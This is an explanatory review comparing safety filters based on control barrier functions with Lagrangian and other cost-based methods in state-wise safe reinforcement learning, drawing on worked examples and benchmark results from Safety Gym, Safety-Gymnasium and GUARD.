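# Safety filters and Lagrangian methods in state-wise safe reinforcement learning: what the empirical comparisons show

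## The two families of methods and what a comparison measures

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error, changing its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds conditions that the agent must respect. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives torque limits on robot arms, minimum distances between vehicles and altitude limits for drones as typical examples. These conditions must hold at every time step, because even one violation can do lasting harm. A robot arm that exceeds its torque limit once may damage itself permanently, even if it stays within the limit the rest of the time.

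Two families of methods are designed to make such conditions hold. Safety filters come from control engineering. A filter checks each action the agent proposes against a mathematical function of the state and, if necessary, corrects the action before the robot carries it out. Cost-based methods come from constrained optimization. They let the agent act, assign a cost whenever it violates a condition, and (in the most common version) raise the weight on that cost until violations become rare enough. A filter needs some way to predict what an action will do, while a cost-based method can work without one but learns from violations, so some violations have to happen first.

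### Constraints on a total and constraints on every step

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution of starting states, a reward function r(x, a), and the probability of each next state x' when the agent takes action a in state x. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is the agent's way of choosing actions, usually a neural network that maps a state to a distribution over actions. The return is the reward that a policy collects over an episode (one attempt at the task), and J(π) is its expected value. Theoretical papers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, but benchmark results are often undiscounted sums.

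A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c and a budget d. In most of the experiments that matter here, c is 1 on a step that violates a constraint and 0 on any other step, so the expected total cost J_C(π) is simply the expected number of violating steps per episode. The agent must maximize J(π) subject to

J_C(π) ≤ d.

*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) defines a state-wise constraint as a limit on the cost of every transition, which is stricter than a limit on the average. With a 0/1 cost the limit is zero, so a policy is acceptable only if it never violates the constraint. In the paper's example, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface, so a low average number of drops is not enough.

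*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) connects the two formulations using the fact that the probability of at least one violation in an episode can never exceed the expected number of violating steps. A budget of 0.01 violating steps per episode therefore guarantees that the probability of a violation in an episode is at most 1%. A budget of 10 guarantees nothing about this probability, which can't exceed 1 anyway. When the budget is zero, the two problems are the same, because cost is never negative, so an expected total of zero rules out violations. In theory, then, anyone who wants a state-wise constraint can write a constrained process with d = 0 and use a cost-based method, but whether training reaches zero cost is an empirical question.

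Zhao and colleagues also distinguish safety after convergence, where only the final policy has to satisfy the constraint, from safety during training, where every intermediate policy has to satisfy it too. Safety after convergence may be enough for an agent that learns in a simulator, but a robot that learns on a factory floor also needs safety during training.

### Cost-based methods

A Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one by putting a price λ ≥ 0, the multiplier, on cost:

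L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

Training adjusts the policy to maximize L and the multiplier λ to minimize it. For any fixed λ, the term λd does not depend on the policy, so maximizing L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the penalized reward r − λc. Each violating step reduces the agent's reward by λ. Suppose a shortcut past an obstacle earns 3 extra units of reward but adds 2 violating steps. Taking the shortcut raises the total penalized reward by 2 when λ = 0.5 and lowers it by 1 when λ = 2.

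The algorithm alternates between the two variables. It runs a batch of episodes, improves the policy on the penalized reward, estimates J_C from the costs it has counted, and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)),

where α is a step size. If λ is 0.5, α is 0.01, the budget is 10 and the last batch averaged 30 violating steps per episode, λ rises to 0.7. If the next batch averages 5, λ falls back to 0.65. The max keeps the price from going negative, since a negative price would reward the agent for violations.

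This formula has two consequences that matter for comparisons with filters. First, λ stops changing either when it has reached zero or when measured cost equals the budget, so a Lagrangian method with a budget of 25 that ends up near 25 violating steps is working as designed. Second, when the budget is zero, J_C − d can never be negative, so λ can never fall, and a single unlucky batch late in training permanently raises it.

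Holding λ constant gives the fixed penalty, the oldest and simplest cost-based method. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei raise two objections to it. First, nobody can tell before training which penalty corresponds to the safety level they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed trade-off makes no provision for safety during training, even if the final policy is safe. An adaptive multiplier automates the search for the right penalty, but it does less to prevent early violations, because λ rises only in response to them.

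Researchers usually add the multiplier to trust region policy optimization (TRPO) or proximal policy optimization (PPO), two general-purpose learning algorithms that keep each new policy close to the previous one. The resulting methods have names such as PPO-Lagrangian. Some variants replace the single number λ with a network that outputs a different multiplier for each state, which suits state-wise constraints better. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), a different kind of cost-based method, searches at every update for the best new policy among those that are close to the old one and whose predicted cost is within the budget. It therefore recalculates the weight on cost each time instead of carrying a multiplier over from the previous update.

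### Safety filters

A control barrier function h assigns a number to each state. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set, and the filter's job is to keep the system inside it. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, use the discrete-time form of the condition, in which each step must satisfy

h(x') ≥ (1 − η)h(x), with η between 0 and 1.

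At each step, h may fall by at most a fraction η of its current value. A smaller η makes the system approach the boundary more gradually, since h can lose at most a tenth of its value per step at η = 0.1, compared with half at η = 0.5. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives a two-line proof that this condition keeps the system safe. If the condition holds at every step, then after k steps h is at least (1 − η)^k times its starting value. This bound is non-negative whenever h starts non-negative, so a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

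The policy proposes an action, and the filter picks the nearest action that satisfies the barrier condition and lies within the limits of the motors. The environment receives this executed action. If the proposal already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. "Nearest" normally means the smallest Euclidean distance, so the result depends on how the designer has scaled the actions. Ray and colleagues warn that methods of this type can be sensitive to that scaling.

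A safety index φ is the same idea with the sign reversed: φ(x) ≤ 0 marks the safe states. Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require

φ(x') ≤ max(φ(x) − η, 0).

Here η is a fixed positive amount rather than a fraction. When φ is above zero, it must drop by at least η per step or reach zero, so from φ = 1 with η = 0.2 the system returns to the safe set within five steps. When φ is already negative, it only has to avoid becoming positive. A safety index therefore does not constrain the agent until it is one step from the boundary, whereas a barrier condition limits how fast the agent can approach the boundary from further away.

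Both conditions depend on x', the state after the action, so the filter must predict x' before the action is taken. Cheng and colleagues use a rough physical model plus a statistical estimate of what the model leaves out. They tighten the barrier condition in proportion to the uncertainty of that estimate, and this tightening is called a margin. Zhao and colleagues don't need equations, but they do need a simulator that the filter can query with a state and a candidate action. The filter must also find the nearest safe action. *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that, in general, this discrete-time problem may be non-convex and too slow to solve in real time. Cheng and colleagues restrict themselves to barrier functions that are linear in the state (up to a constant) and dynamics that are linear in the action, which leaves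 an optimization problem that standard solvers handle quickly.

There may also be no action that satisfies the barrier condition, for example when the motors are too weak. Cheng and colleagues' filter handles this case with a slack variable, which allows a shortfall in the condition but penalizes it very heavily (by a factor such as 10^12). The filter then executes the action with the smallest shortfall.

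The safety layer falls between the two families. It corrects proposed actions as a filter does, but it has no barrier function. Instead, it uses a model learned from data, usually linear in the action, to predict the next cost, and replaces the proposed action with the nearest one whose predicted cost is acceptable. Its guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the prediction is. When a benchmark reports that "filters" did badly, the filters it tested may have been safety layers.

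### A cart and an obstacle

This example applies both families of methods to the same control step. A cart is 2.3 m from an obstacle and closing at 2 m/s. It must stay at least 1 m away and can brake at up to 2 m/s². Each control step lasts 0.1 s. Here d is the distance to the obstacle, not a budget.

The obvious barrier function is the spare distance, d − 1. It fails for a reason that Zhao and colleagues explain with a speeding vehicle: some states satisfy the position limit now and still lead to a collision whatever the driver does. At 1.1 m and 2 m/s the cart has 0.1 m to spare, yet under full braking it covers 0.19 m in the next step. The barrier function has to count such states as unsafe already. Under full braking the cart needs v²/(2 × 2) = v²/4 metres to stop, so a suitable choice is

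h = d − 1 − v²/4.

At the start h = 2.3 − 1 − 1 = 0.3. With η = 0.5, the next state must have h' ≥ 0.15.

The policy outputs an acceleration of +1 m/s², perhaps because it is rewarded for speed. Over 0.1 s the cart would cover 0.205 m and reach 2.1 m/s. That gives h' = 2.095 − 1 − 2.1²/4 = −0.0075, which is outside the safe set. For a general acceleration a, h' = 0.1 − 0.105a − 0.0025a², and setting this equal to 0.15 gives a ≈ −0.48. The filter executes this acceleration because any milder braking would violate the condition, which makes it the permitted value closest to the policy's output.

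| Acceleration (m/s²) | Gap after the step (m) | Speed after the step (m/s) | h' | h' ≥ 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (proposed) | 2.095 | 2.10 | −0.008 | no |
| 0 | 2.100 | 2.00 | 0.10 | no |
| −0.48 (executed) | 2.102 | 1.95 | 0.15 | yes |
| −2 (full braking) | 2.110 | 1.80 | 0.30 | yes |

Full braking leaves h unchanged, so at least one available action satisfies the condition as long as h is not negative and the cart is still moving forward. This makes h a valid function here. If the policy kept proposing +1, the filter would execute about −1.2 on the following step and −1.6 on the one after, braking harder as h shrinks. A safety-index filter with φ = −h would trim the first proposal only slightly, to +0.93, and then have to brake at full force on the next step.

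Suppose the cart is instead trained with a Lagrangian method and no filter. The environment then receives +1. The gap after the step is 2.095 m, well above the limit, and the cost is 0. But the cart can no longer avoid a violation, because even if it brakes fully from then on, it stops 0.99 m from the obstacle. The first cost of 1 arrives ten steps after the decision that caused it. λ changes only after the episode has ended and its violating steps have entered the estimate of J_C, and only then can a policy update make acceleration less likely in similar states. After enough such episodes, the policy may well learn from the violations to brake at 2.3 m by itself, perhaps more smoothly than the filter does.

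### What an experiment counts

Return measures how well the agent does its task. On the safety side, researchers count several different things:

- violating steps: the number of time steps on which a constraint fails, usually as an average per episode;
- unsafe episodes: the number or share of episodes with at least one violating step;
- training violations: every violation that occurs while the policy is still learning, as opposed to those of the finished policy in a separate test.

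Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the return and episode cost of the final policy together with a cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. They concede that a run whose cost fluctuates widely can have the same rate as a steady one, and that a very long run can average out high costs early in training.

An expected budget limits the average number of violations, not how they are distributed across episodes. If the budget is 10 violating steps per 1,000-step episode, a policy that violates the constraint on 10 steps of every episode meets it, and so does a policy that violates it on all 1,000 steps of one episode in 100 and never in the other 99.

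| Over 100 episodes | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Violating steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average per episode | 10 | 10 |
| Share of steps in violation | 1% | 1% |
| Unsafe episodes | 100 | 1 |

A Lagrangian method treats A and B the same, since J_C − d is zero for both and the multiplier does not change. Both fail the state-wise standard. Which is more dangerous depends on what a violating step represents. If it is a brief intrusion into a marked area, B's thousand consecutive violating steps may be more serious; if any contact breaks something, A breaks something in every episode. The choice among these measures can therefore decide which method ranks first.

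The cost signal often combines several kinds of violation, while a filter acts only on those that have a barrier condition. A protected constraint is a scored constraint with such a condition. For example, a robot whose filter covers forbidden zones but not fragile objects can accumulate a high cost from the objects even when the filter works correctly.

### The test suites

Most of the evidence comes from a few simulated test suites, which differ in what they offer each family of methods. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) has three robots (a simple point, a car and the four-legged Doggo) that must reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards, vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving "gremlins". It has 18 environments with constraints and nine without, and it shuffles the layout at the start of every episode. Each unsafe interaction has a cost of 1 by default, and the benchmark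 experiments of Ray and colleagues merge all kinds of interaction into one 0/1 cost signal.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended that suite in *Safety-Gymnasium*. They kept the original robots and tasks, added a racing car and an ant-shaped robot, and introduced speed limits for running robots, tasks with several agents, and tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. An accompanying library contains 16 algorithms, which they compared under a cost limit of 25 per episode.

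Safe-Control-Gym (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), by contrast, has simple machines and supplies the equations of motion and the constraints in symbolic form, so that a barrier filter can use them directly. The machines are a cart with a pole balanced on it and two simplified quadrotors, one moving only up and down and the other in a vertical plane. The tasks are to hold a position or follow a path. The suite can also inject noise, outside forces or wrong physical parameters to test what happens when the equations are inaccurate. The paper reports the fraction of time that a controller spends violating the constraints.

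*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) has the widest range of robots of the four, with 11 that include robot arms, a drone and a humanoid. It defines 72 test suites, some with "ghosts" that move towards the robot. It compares eight algorithms, all built on TRPO with the same network size, and sets the target cost to zero for every safe method. One is unconstrained TRPO, five build the constraint into the policy's training, and two correct actions using a learned estimate of cost. GUARD admits only model-free methods, so it includes no filter with a barrier function.

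## The case for filters: no violations in training and no loss of return

Advocates of filters object most to the fact that a cost-based method has to violate constraints to learn. Cheng and colleagues argue that no model-free algorithm can rule out violations early in training. If the barrier function is valid and the predictions are accurate, a filtered robot is as safe on the first step of training, when the policy is close to random, as on the last.

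Advocates also claim that a filter need not reduce return. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that a good filter blocks only actions that no safe policy could take, so the agent can still earn any return that a safe policy could. They describe as a misconception the view, held by many researchers, that restricting what the agent can try will slow learning or leave it with a worse policy.

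### Early evidence: a pendulum and a line of cars

In 2019, Cheng and colleagues described what they called the first algorithm to combine barrier-function filters with model-free reinforcement learning for nonlinear systems. They ran two existing learners, TRPO and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), with and without the filter.

The first task was to balance a simulated pendulum upright without letting it lean more than 1 radian (57°) to either side. The filter's model was deliberately wrong, with mass and length both set to 1.4 instead of the true value of 1. A statistical model called a Gaussian process learned the model's error from roughly the latest 1,000 data points. The guarantee is probabilistic because the filter's margin depends on the Gaussian process's uncertainty. For example, a margin of twice the uncertainty corresponds to 95% confidence in the estimate.

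Neither filtered learner left the safe range during training, while both unfiltered learners left it by a wide margin. The filtered learners also converged faster and more reliably, though unfiltered TRPO and DDPG sometimes found an equally good controller. Under the first policy, the pendulum leaned near the edge of the safe range, and the filter kept it from falling by correcting the policy's bad actions. By the end of training, the filter made no corrections because the learned controller kept the pendulum upright without them.

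In the second task, five cars drove along a straight road, and the agent controlled the fourth car's acceleration to save fuel in congested traffic. The filter enforced a minimum gap of 2 m between cars, and the reward already penalized gaps of 3 m or less. The filter's model was again crude. It ignored the resistance that slows a moving car and represented the drivers in front and behind inaccurately, and the simulation added noise to every car's acceleration. No gap fell below 2 m with the filter, whereas almost all trials without it had collisions, even late in training. DDPG never learned to drive well with or without the filter. Cheng and colleagues consider it a crucial benefit that the filter keeps the car safe even if learning fails.

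These experiments show that a filter can work with a poor model, but they don't compare the two families. The unfiltered learners had no cost signal or budget, and Cheng and colleagues ran neither CPO nor a Lagrangian method. They also assumed a valid barrier function, though they say finding one is difficult and takes a lot of computation. Finding one was easier for the pendulum because its motor could deliver 15 units of torque, and holding the pendulum still at the edge of the safe range takes only about 4.2 (with gravity at the simulator's usual value of 10).

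Hamilton (2020), in *A Brief Look into How Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods Compare*, reran the DDPG pendulum code with three random seeds. The filtered version started every training episode inside the safe range, whereas ordinary DDPG started with the pendulum at any angle. When Hamilton gave unfiltered DDPG the same safe starts, it learned about as fast as the filtered version. The filtered version's faster learning in the original experiment may therefore be due more to its starting positions than to the filter.

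Hamilton also found that one of the three filtered policies failed all 100 of its test runs with the filter switched on, while all the unfiltered policies passed theirs. This is weaker evidence against filters, because Hamilton had changed the task to one with a safe range of 15° and a torque limit of 2. Holding the pendulum still at 15° takes about 1.3 units of torque, which leaves little to stop it if it is moving outwards. A filter can't help when no available action can keep the pendulum within the safe range, and Hamilton doesn't report whether that happened. The test also covered only finished policies, so it didn't measure violations during training.

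Later barrier-based work by Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, included a constrained baseline, CPO. They consider a system whose own motion is unknown and whose response to actions is only roughly known (for instance, that steering left turns the vehicle left). They prove that a single observation of such a system cannot guarantee safety, but that a recent history of any nonzero length can. Their method leaves the policy alone until the barrier function drops to a threshold. It then uses how the state just changed under the last action to compute a correction that makes the barrier function rise again. On a simulated vehicle-steering task, CPO spent less time in violation than REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, but neither reached zero. REINFORCE with the correction had no violations, converged about as fast and finished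 the task in about as many steps. The guarantee holds only in the limit as the time between control steps shrinks to zero.

### Eight Safety Gym environments with a budget of zero

Zhao and colleagues tested their implicit safe set filter against both PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, on tasks from Safety Gym. Their safety index for one obstacle is, in the form used for the experiments,

φ = σ + d_min − d − k·ḋ.

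Here d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest distance allowed, σ is a small safety allowance, and ḋ is the rate at which the distance changes, which is negative when the robot approaches. With k = 0.5, the index becomes positive half a unit further from the obstacle for a robot approaching at 1 unit per second than for one standing still. The speed term is essential. When Zhao and colleagues removed it and examined a randomly chosen unsafe state, no available action lowered the index. A larger k gives the filter more safe actions to choose from, but keeps the robot further from obstacles and lowers the return. The best k is therefore the smallest that always leaves a safe action.

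To find the nearest safe action, the filter tries candidates in the simulator (a form of model knowledge) and then restores the simulator to its earlier state. It starts from the proposed action and searches outwards in several random directions, doubling the step size until it reaches a safe action. It then narrows down the boundary between safe and unsafe actions by repeated halving and executes the closest safe action found. If no random direction leads to a safe action, it searches a grid. Using more directions gives a better approximation of the nearest safe action, which affects the return. On one task, a filter with three directions achieved 74% of the return of a filter with ten.

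The comparison used the two-dimensional point robot in eight environments. In six, the robot had to reach a goal, and in two it had to push a box to a goal. The obstacles were either hazards, which are forbidden circles on the ground, or solid pillars. Touching a pillar incurred a cost of 1 per step. Entering a hazard incurred a cost equal to the depth of the intrusion, instead of the usual 0 or 1.

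Zhao and colleagues trained five agents: plain PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, PPO with a safety layer, and PPO with the safety-index filter. All used networks of the same size and ran with five random seeds each. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had a cost budget of zero and otherwise used Safety Gym's default settings. The table gives each method's final return and its cost rate over all of training, both as multiples of plain PPO's. The filter's cost rate is not in the table because the filter had a cost rate and a final cost per episode of zero in every environment.

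| Task, obstacles and size | Return: filter | Return: PPO-Lagrangian | Return: CPO | Return: safety layer | Cost rate: PPO-Lagrangian | Cost rate: CPO | Cost rate: safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 1 hazard, 0.05 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| Goal, 4 hazards, 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Goal, 1 hazard, 0.15 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 1.05 |
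| Goal, 4 hazards, 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.04 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1.06 |
| Goal, 1 pillar, 0.15 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 1.06 |
| Goal, 4 pillars, 0.15 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Push, 1 hazard, 0.15 | 0.84 | 1.12 | 0.87 | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Push, 4 hazards, 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 1.21 |
| Mean | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.98 |

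Even with a budget of zero, PPO-Lagrangian accumulated between 16% and 86% of plain PPO's cost during training, and CPO between 22% and 94%. Both did worst with a single small hazard, where they were hardly safer than PPO. This is probably because the robot seldom ran into the hazard and so had few costs to learn from.

The safety layer barely reduced cost. Zhao and colleagues blame its linear prediction of the next cost, which is inaccurate for strongly nonlinear physics, and its direct use of the cost function, which no action can lower in some states. Correcting actions is therefore not enough, and the filter succeeded because it also had a suitable index and accurate predictions.

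In this experiment, the filter's perfect safety usually came with a small loss of return and occasionally a large one. Zhao and colleagues report its return as 95% of that of the other three safe methods, with a standard deviation of 9%. With a single obstacle on the Goal task, the filtered agent earned at least as much as plain PPO. With four obstacles, it earned 3% to 10% less. On the Push task, its return was 16% and 27% below PPO's. The cost-based methods lost about as much as the filter on Push with four hazards, but with one hazard PPO-Lagrangian earned a third more than the filtered agent.

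Some of the baseline costs look like copying errors. CPO has the same final episode cost, 0.328 of PPO's, in three environments. The safety layer has the same two cost figures (0.948 and 1.063) for four hazards as for one pillar. Separate training runs are unlikely to agree to three decimal places, so the exact baseline costs deserve little weight. The filter's zeros don't depend on them.

Zhao and colleagues also tried the filter on Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 control inputs, compared with two for the point robot. In the one environment they tested, Goal with a single hazard of size 0.15, the filtered agent had no violations and the highest return. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO both earned much less than plain PPO. But the filter was slow. Without parallel computing, it took an average of 0.46 seconds to find a safe action for Doggo and 0.08 seconds for the point robot, almost all of it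 spent running the simulator.

The zeros come with a proof, and the proof has conditions:

- At most one obstacle may be close enough to matter at any time. The proof shows that the robot can always avoid a single obstacle, but two at once might require opposite turns.
- The robot and the obstacles are circles on a flat surface.
- Within fixed limits, the robot can produce any combination of acceleration and turning rate, and it holds both constant during a control step.
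- The same action in the same state always has the same result.

Zhao and colleagues describe the conditions on obstacles and motion as easy to meet in practice. That is plausible for one to four small obstacles in an open arena, but less plausible for a crowded room. The length of the control step also matters. In a separate test with a simple wheeled robot, a filter that treated time as continuous let the safety index jump to a large positive value, even with steps of only a hundredth of a second, while the version designed for discrete steps brought the index down steadily.

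### Why a perfect filter costs no return

The Safety Gym results don't show whether the loss of return came from filtering itself or from that particular filter. Oh and colleagues address this with a theorem. They start from the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every state it might lead to is in that set. A perfect filter, which they also call least restrictive, always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe.

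The theorem says that if an agent trains with a perfect filter and keeps it on afterwards, three things hold:

- The agent never violates the constraint during training, whatever algorithm it uses.
- An algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges with the filter in place.
- A policy that is within ε of the best possible value in the filtered environment is, once its actions have passed through the filter, within ε of the best policy that never violates the constraint.

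The proof of the third part treats the filter as part of the environment. Write F(x, a) for the action that the filter executes when the agent proposes a in state x, and V(x) for the best discounted return obtainable from x. In the filtered environment V satisfies

V(x) = max over all a of [ r(x, F(x, a)) + γ E V(x') ],

where x' is the state that follows the executed action. For an agent that may choose only safe actions, the equation is

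V(x) = max over safe a of [ r(x, a) + γ E V(x') ].

The filter passes safe actions on unchanged and replaces each unsafe action with a safe one, so as a ranges over all possible proposals, F(x, a) ranges over exactly the safe actions. Both maxima are therefore over the same actions. Since γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the equation has only one solution, so the best achievable value is the same in both cases.

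Suppose that in some state, actions A and B are safe, and the filter replaces action C with B. The filtered agent's best choice is still the better of A and B. The agent needs no information about the filter, because it learns that proposing C has the same result as proposing B.

Many entirely safe filters don't meet the definition of a perfect filter. In the cart example, the barrier filter with η = 0.5 rejected an acceleration of zero, which would have kept h at 0.10, well inside the safe set. This filter prevents violations but is not least restrictive, so the theorem's guarantee about return doesn't apply to it. The safety-index filter, which reduced the proposed acceleration only to +0.93, is perfect in this example because it intervened only when the next state would have left the safe set. This difference may also explain the lost return in Safety Gym, since a filter that keeps the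 robot further from hazards than necessary, or misses the nearest safe action, can lower the return without contradicting the theorem.

Besides a perfect filter, the theorem requires every training episode to start in a state from which the agent can stay safe. The dynamics, the rewards and the filter must not change over time. Cheng and colleagues' filter violates this condition during training because it updates its model as data come in. The learning algorithm must also meet its usual convergence conditions, such as enough exploration, in the filtered environment.

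Even then, the theorem guarantees no loss of return only relative to the best policy that never violates the constraint. A policy with a budget of 25 violating steps may earn more. The guarantee also applies only to the return that the agent approaches in the long run, so it doesn't establish how long training will take.

### Goal and Circle: an experimental test

Oh and colleagues tested their claim in Safety-Gymnasium with a two-wheel-drive car. On the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed position inside a square wall without touching the wall or any of four pillars. On the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle and had to stay inside a wall.

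Oh and colleagues used learned reachability filters, not barrier functions. A reachability filter estimates whether the system can still avoid failure if it acts as safely as possible from now on. They trained a cautious fallback policy and a network that estimates how safe a state is. When the filter rejects a proposed action, it hands control to the fallback policy instead of searching for the nearest safe action. This training took 2 million simulator steps before the main experiment, and the results don't include any violations committed during it.

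Oh and colleagues built two versions of the filter. With the value-based filter, the car executes the proposed action if the network's safety estimate is above a threshold. They chose the threshold for each task by trying several values and keeping the one with the best return and fewest violations. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action and then the fallback policy for up to 100 steps, and accepts the proposal only if the car comes to rest without a violation. A stationary car is safe in both tasks, so every accepted action comes with a tested plan for stopping, which the car can follow if the next proposal fails the check. This works as long as the simulator predicts the car's motion correctly, and here the simulator was also the test environment.

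Oh and colleagues trained the task policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), a general-purpose algorithm that learns from stored experience. They compared against CPO and ordinary SAC without a filter, but ran no Lagrangian baseline. For ordinary SAC, a violation ended the episode and cut off all future reward, which gave the agent some incentive to avoid violations. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 training steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

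The rollout-based filter had no training violations on either task with any seed. The value-based filter had some because its network made errors, but fewer than either baseline. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and ordinary SAC had the most on Circle. SAC's violations levelled off as it learned to avoid them, but only after it had committed many. Both filters relied on the same kind of learned safety policy, but only the rollout-based filter checked its decisions in simulation. The difference in their results shows how much the case for filters depends on the filter being valid.

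On the Goal task, agents trained with either filter ended with almost the same return, and they matched ordinary SAC. CPO was well behind after 100,000 steps but caught up when Oh and colleagues trained it to convergence. The short budget put CPO at a disadvantage because it can't reuse old experience as SAC does. Its policy network was also smaller, with 64 units per layer compared with 256. The Goal result therefore supports the claim that filtering doesn't reduce final return, but it isn't good evidence that filtered agents outperform constrained ones.

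On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned much faster than the others and finished with a clearly higher return. CPO earned almost nothing within the training budget, and after convergence it reached about the level of ordinary SAC and the value-based filter, which was still below the rollout-based filter. Oh and colleagues suggest that the layout explains the difference. Driving faster around the circle brings the car closer to the wall, so an unfiltered agent keeps crashing while it explores, and each crash ends the episode. The filter prevents those crashes, so the agent spends its training steps on useful driving. On Goal, the direct route is often clear of obstacles, so the filter has less to prevent and helps the agent less.

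The theorem guarantees only that a filtered agent can match the best safe policy, so it does not explain why the filtered agent earned a higher return than ordinary SAC on Circle. Ordinary SAC could have learned the same policy as the filtered agent, so its lower return means it learned a worse one. Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense. The rollout-based filter can reject a safe action when its fallback policy fails to stop the car, but this did not visibly reduce return on these two tasks.

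## The case for cost-based methods: no model needed, and better results on complex robots

Every filter that reached zero violations relied on some knowledge of how the robot responds to its actions, such as a rough physical model or a simulator it could query. Advocates of cost-based methods point to tasks where nobody has that knowledge. A Lagrangian method needs only a signal that a violation has happened. Anyone who can recognize a violation can supply that signal, even if they can't write a function that predicts one.

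Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) write in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that barrier functions tend to certify too small a set of states as safe, and that there is no systematic way to find them for general nonlinear systems.

Cost-based methods also apply to every constraint whose violations add to the cost. In Safety Gym's button task, the robot must avoid fast-moving objects, hazardous areas and wrong buttons, and a single cost signal covers all three. A filter would need a barrier condition for each, plus a prediction of where the moving objects will go.

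Advocates concede that methods that learn from costs commit some violations during training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, aim for a safe final policy and leave violation-free training to methods with a known model or a carefully designed safety function. The case for cost-based methods therefore depends mainly on how their trained policies behave.

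### GUARD: nine robots and eight algorithms

The broadest evidence comes from GUARD. Zhao and colleagues ran 45 of its 72 test suites. They tested nine robots on four tasks with eight fixed hazards, and repeated one task with eight ghosts that chase the robot. The robots were a point, a swimmer, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a humanoid, a four-legged ant, a drone, and arms with three and six joints. The tasks were to reach goals (Goal), push a ball to a goal (Push), follow moving targets (Chase) and keep moving targets out of a protected circle (Defense).

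Because all eight algorithms share TRPO, differences in the results should come from how each handles safety. Besides plain TRPO, they were:

- TRPO-Lagrangian, which has a single multiplier.
- Feasible actor-critic (FAC), in which a network outputs a different multiplier for each state.
- Interior-point policy optimization (IPO), which adds a logarithmic penalty that grows as expected cost approaches the budget.
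- CPO, and a variant called projection-based CPO (PCPO) that first takes the best step for reward and then moves the policy back towards the constraint.
- The safety layer.
- The unrolling safety layer (USL), which learns to predict an action's long-run cost and adjusts the action in small steps until the prediction is acceptable.

The two layers need data before they can predict costs, so the first third of their training used plain TRPO with no protection. Training lasted 6 million steps for most robots and 30 million for the ant and the walker. Each figure is an average over only two random seeds, so small differences mean little.

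The table gives the return and cost per episode at the end of training for three robots on the Goal task with fixed hazards.

| Algorithm | Ant: return | Ant: cost | Three-joint arm: return | Three-joint arm: cost | Drone: return | Drone: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO (unconstrained) | 59.4 | 8.0 | 19.9 | 23.9 | 19.6 | 1.68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 35.0 | 2.8 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 17.5 | 1.05 |
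| FAC | 48.3 | 5.7 | 10.1 | 3.3 | 17.0 | 1.09 |
| IPO | 2.6 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 12.6 | 15.7 | 0.89 |
| CPO | 60.2 | 8.1 | 16.3 | 22.1 | 18.4 | 1.02 |
| PCPO | 60.4 | 8.9 | 21.5 | 16.3 | 5.0 | 0.23 |
| Safety layer | 24.1 | 46.0 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 11.0 | 0.20 |
| USL | 59.2 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 8.7 | 17.4 | 1.12 |

TRPO-Lagrangian was the safest method on the ant, where it cut cost by 65% compared with TRPO but also lost 41% of the return. On the walker, it cut cost by 66% and lost 40% of the return. FAC lost less return on both robots but also cut cost less. CPO and PCPO matched TRPO's return and cost on the ant.

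The advantage doesn't extend to every legged robot. On the humanoid, TRPO-Lagrangian lost almost half the return and reduced cost by only 7%. CPO was the safest method there, with 26% less cost than TRPO and no loss of return.

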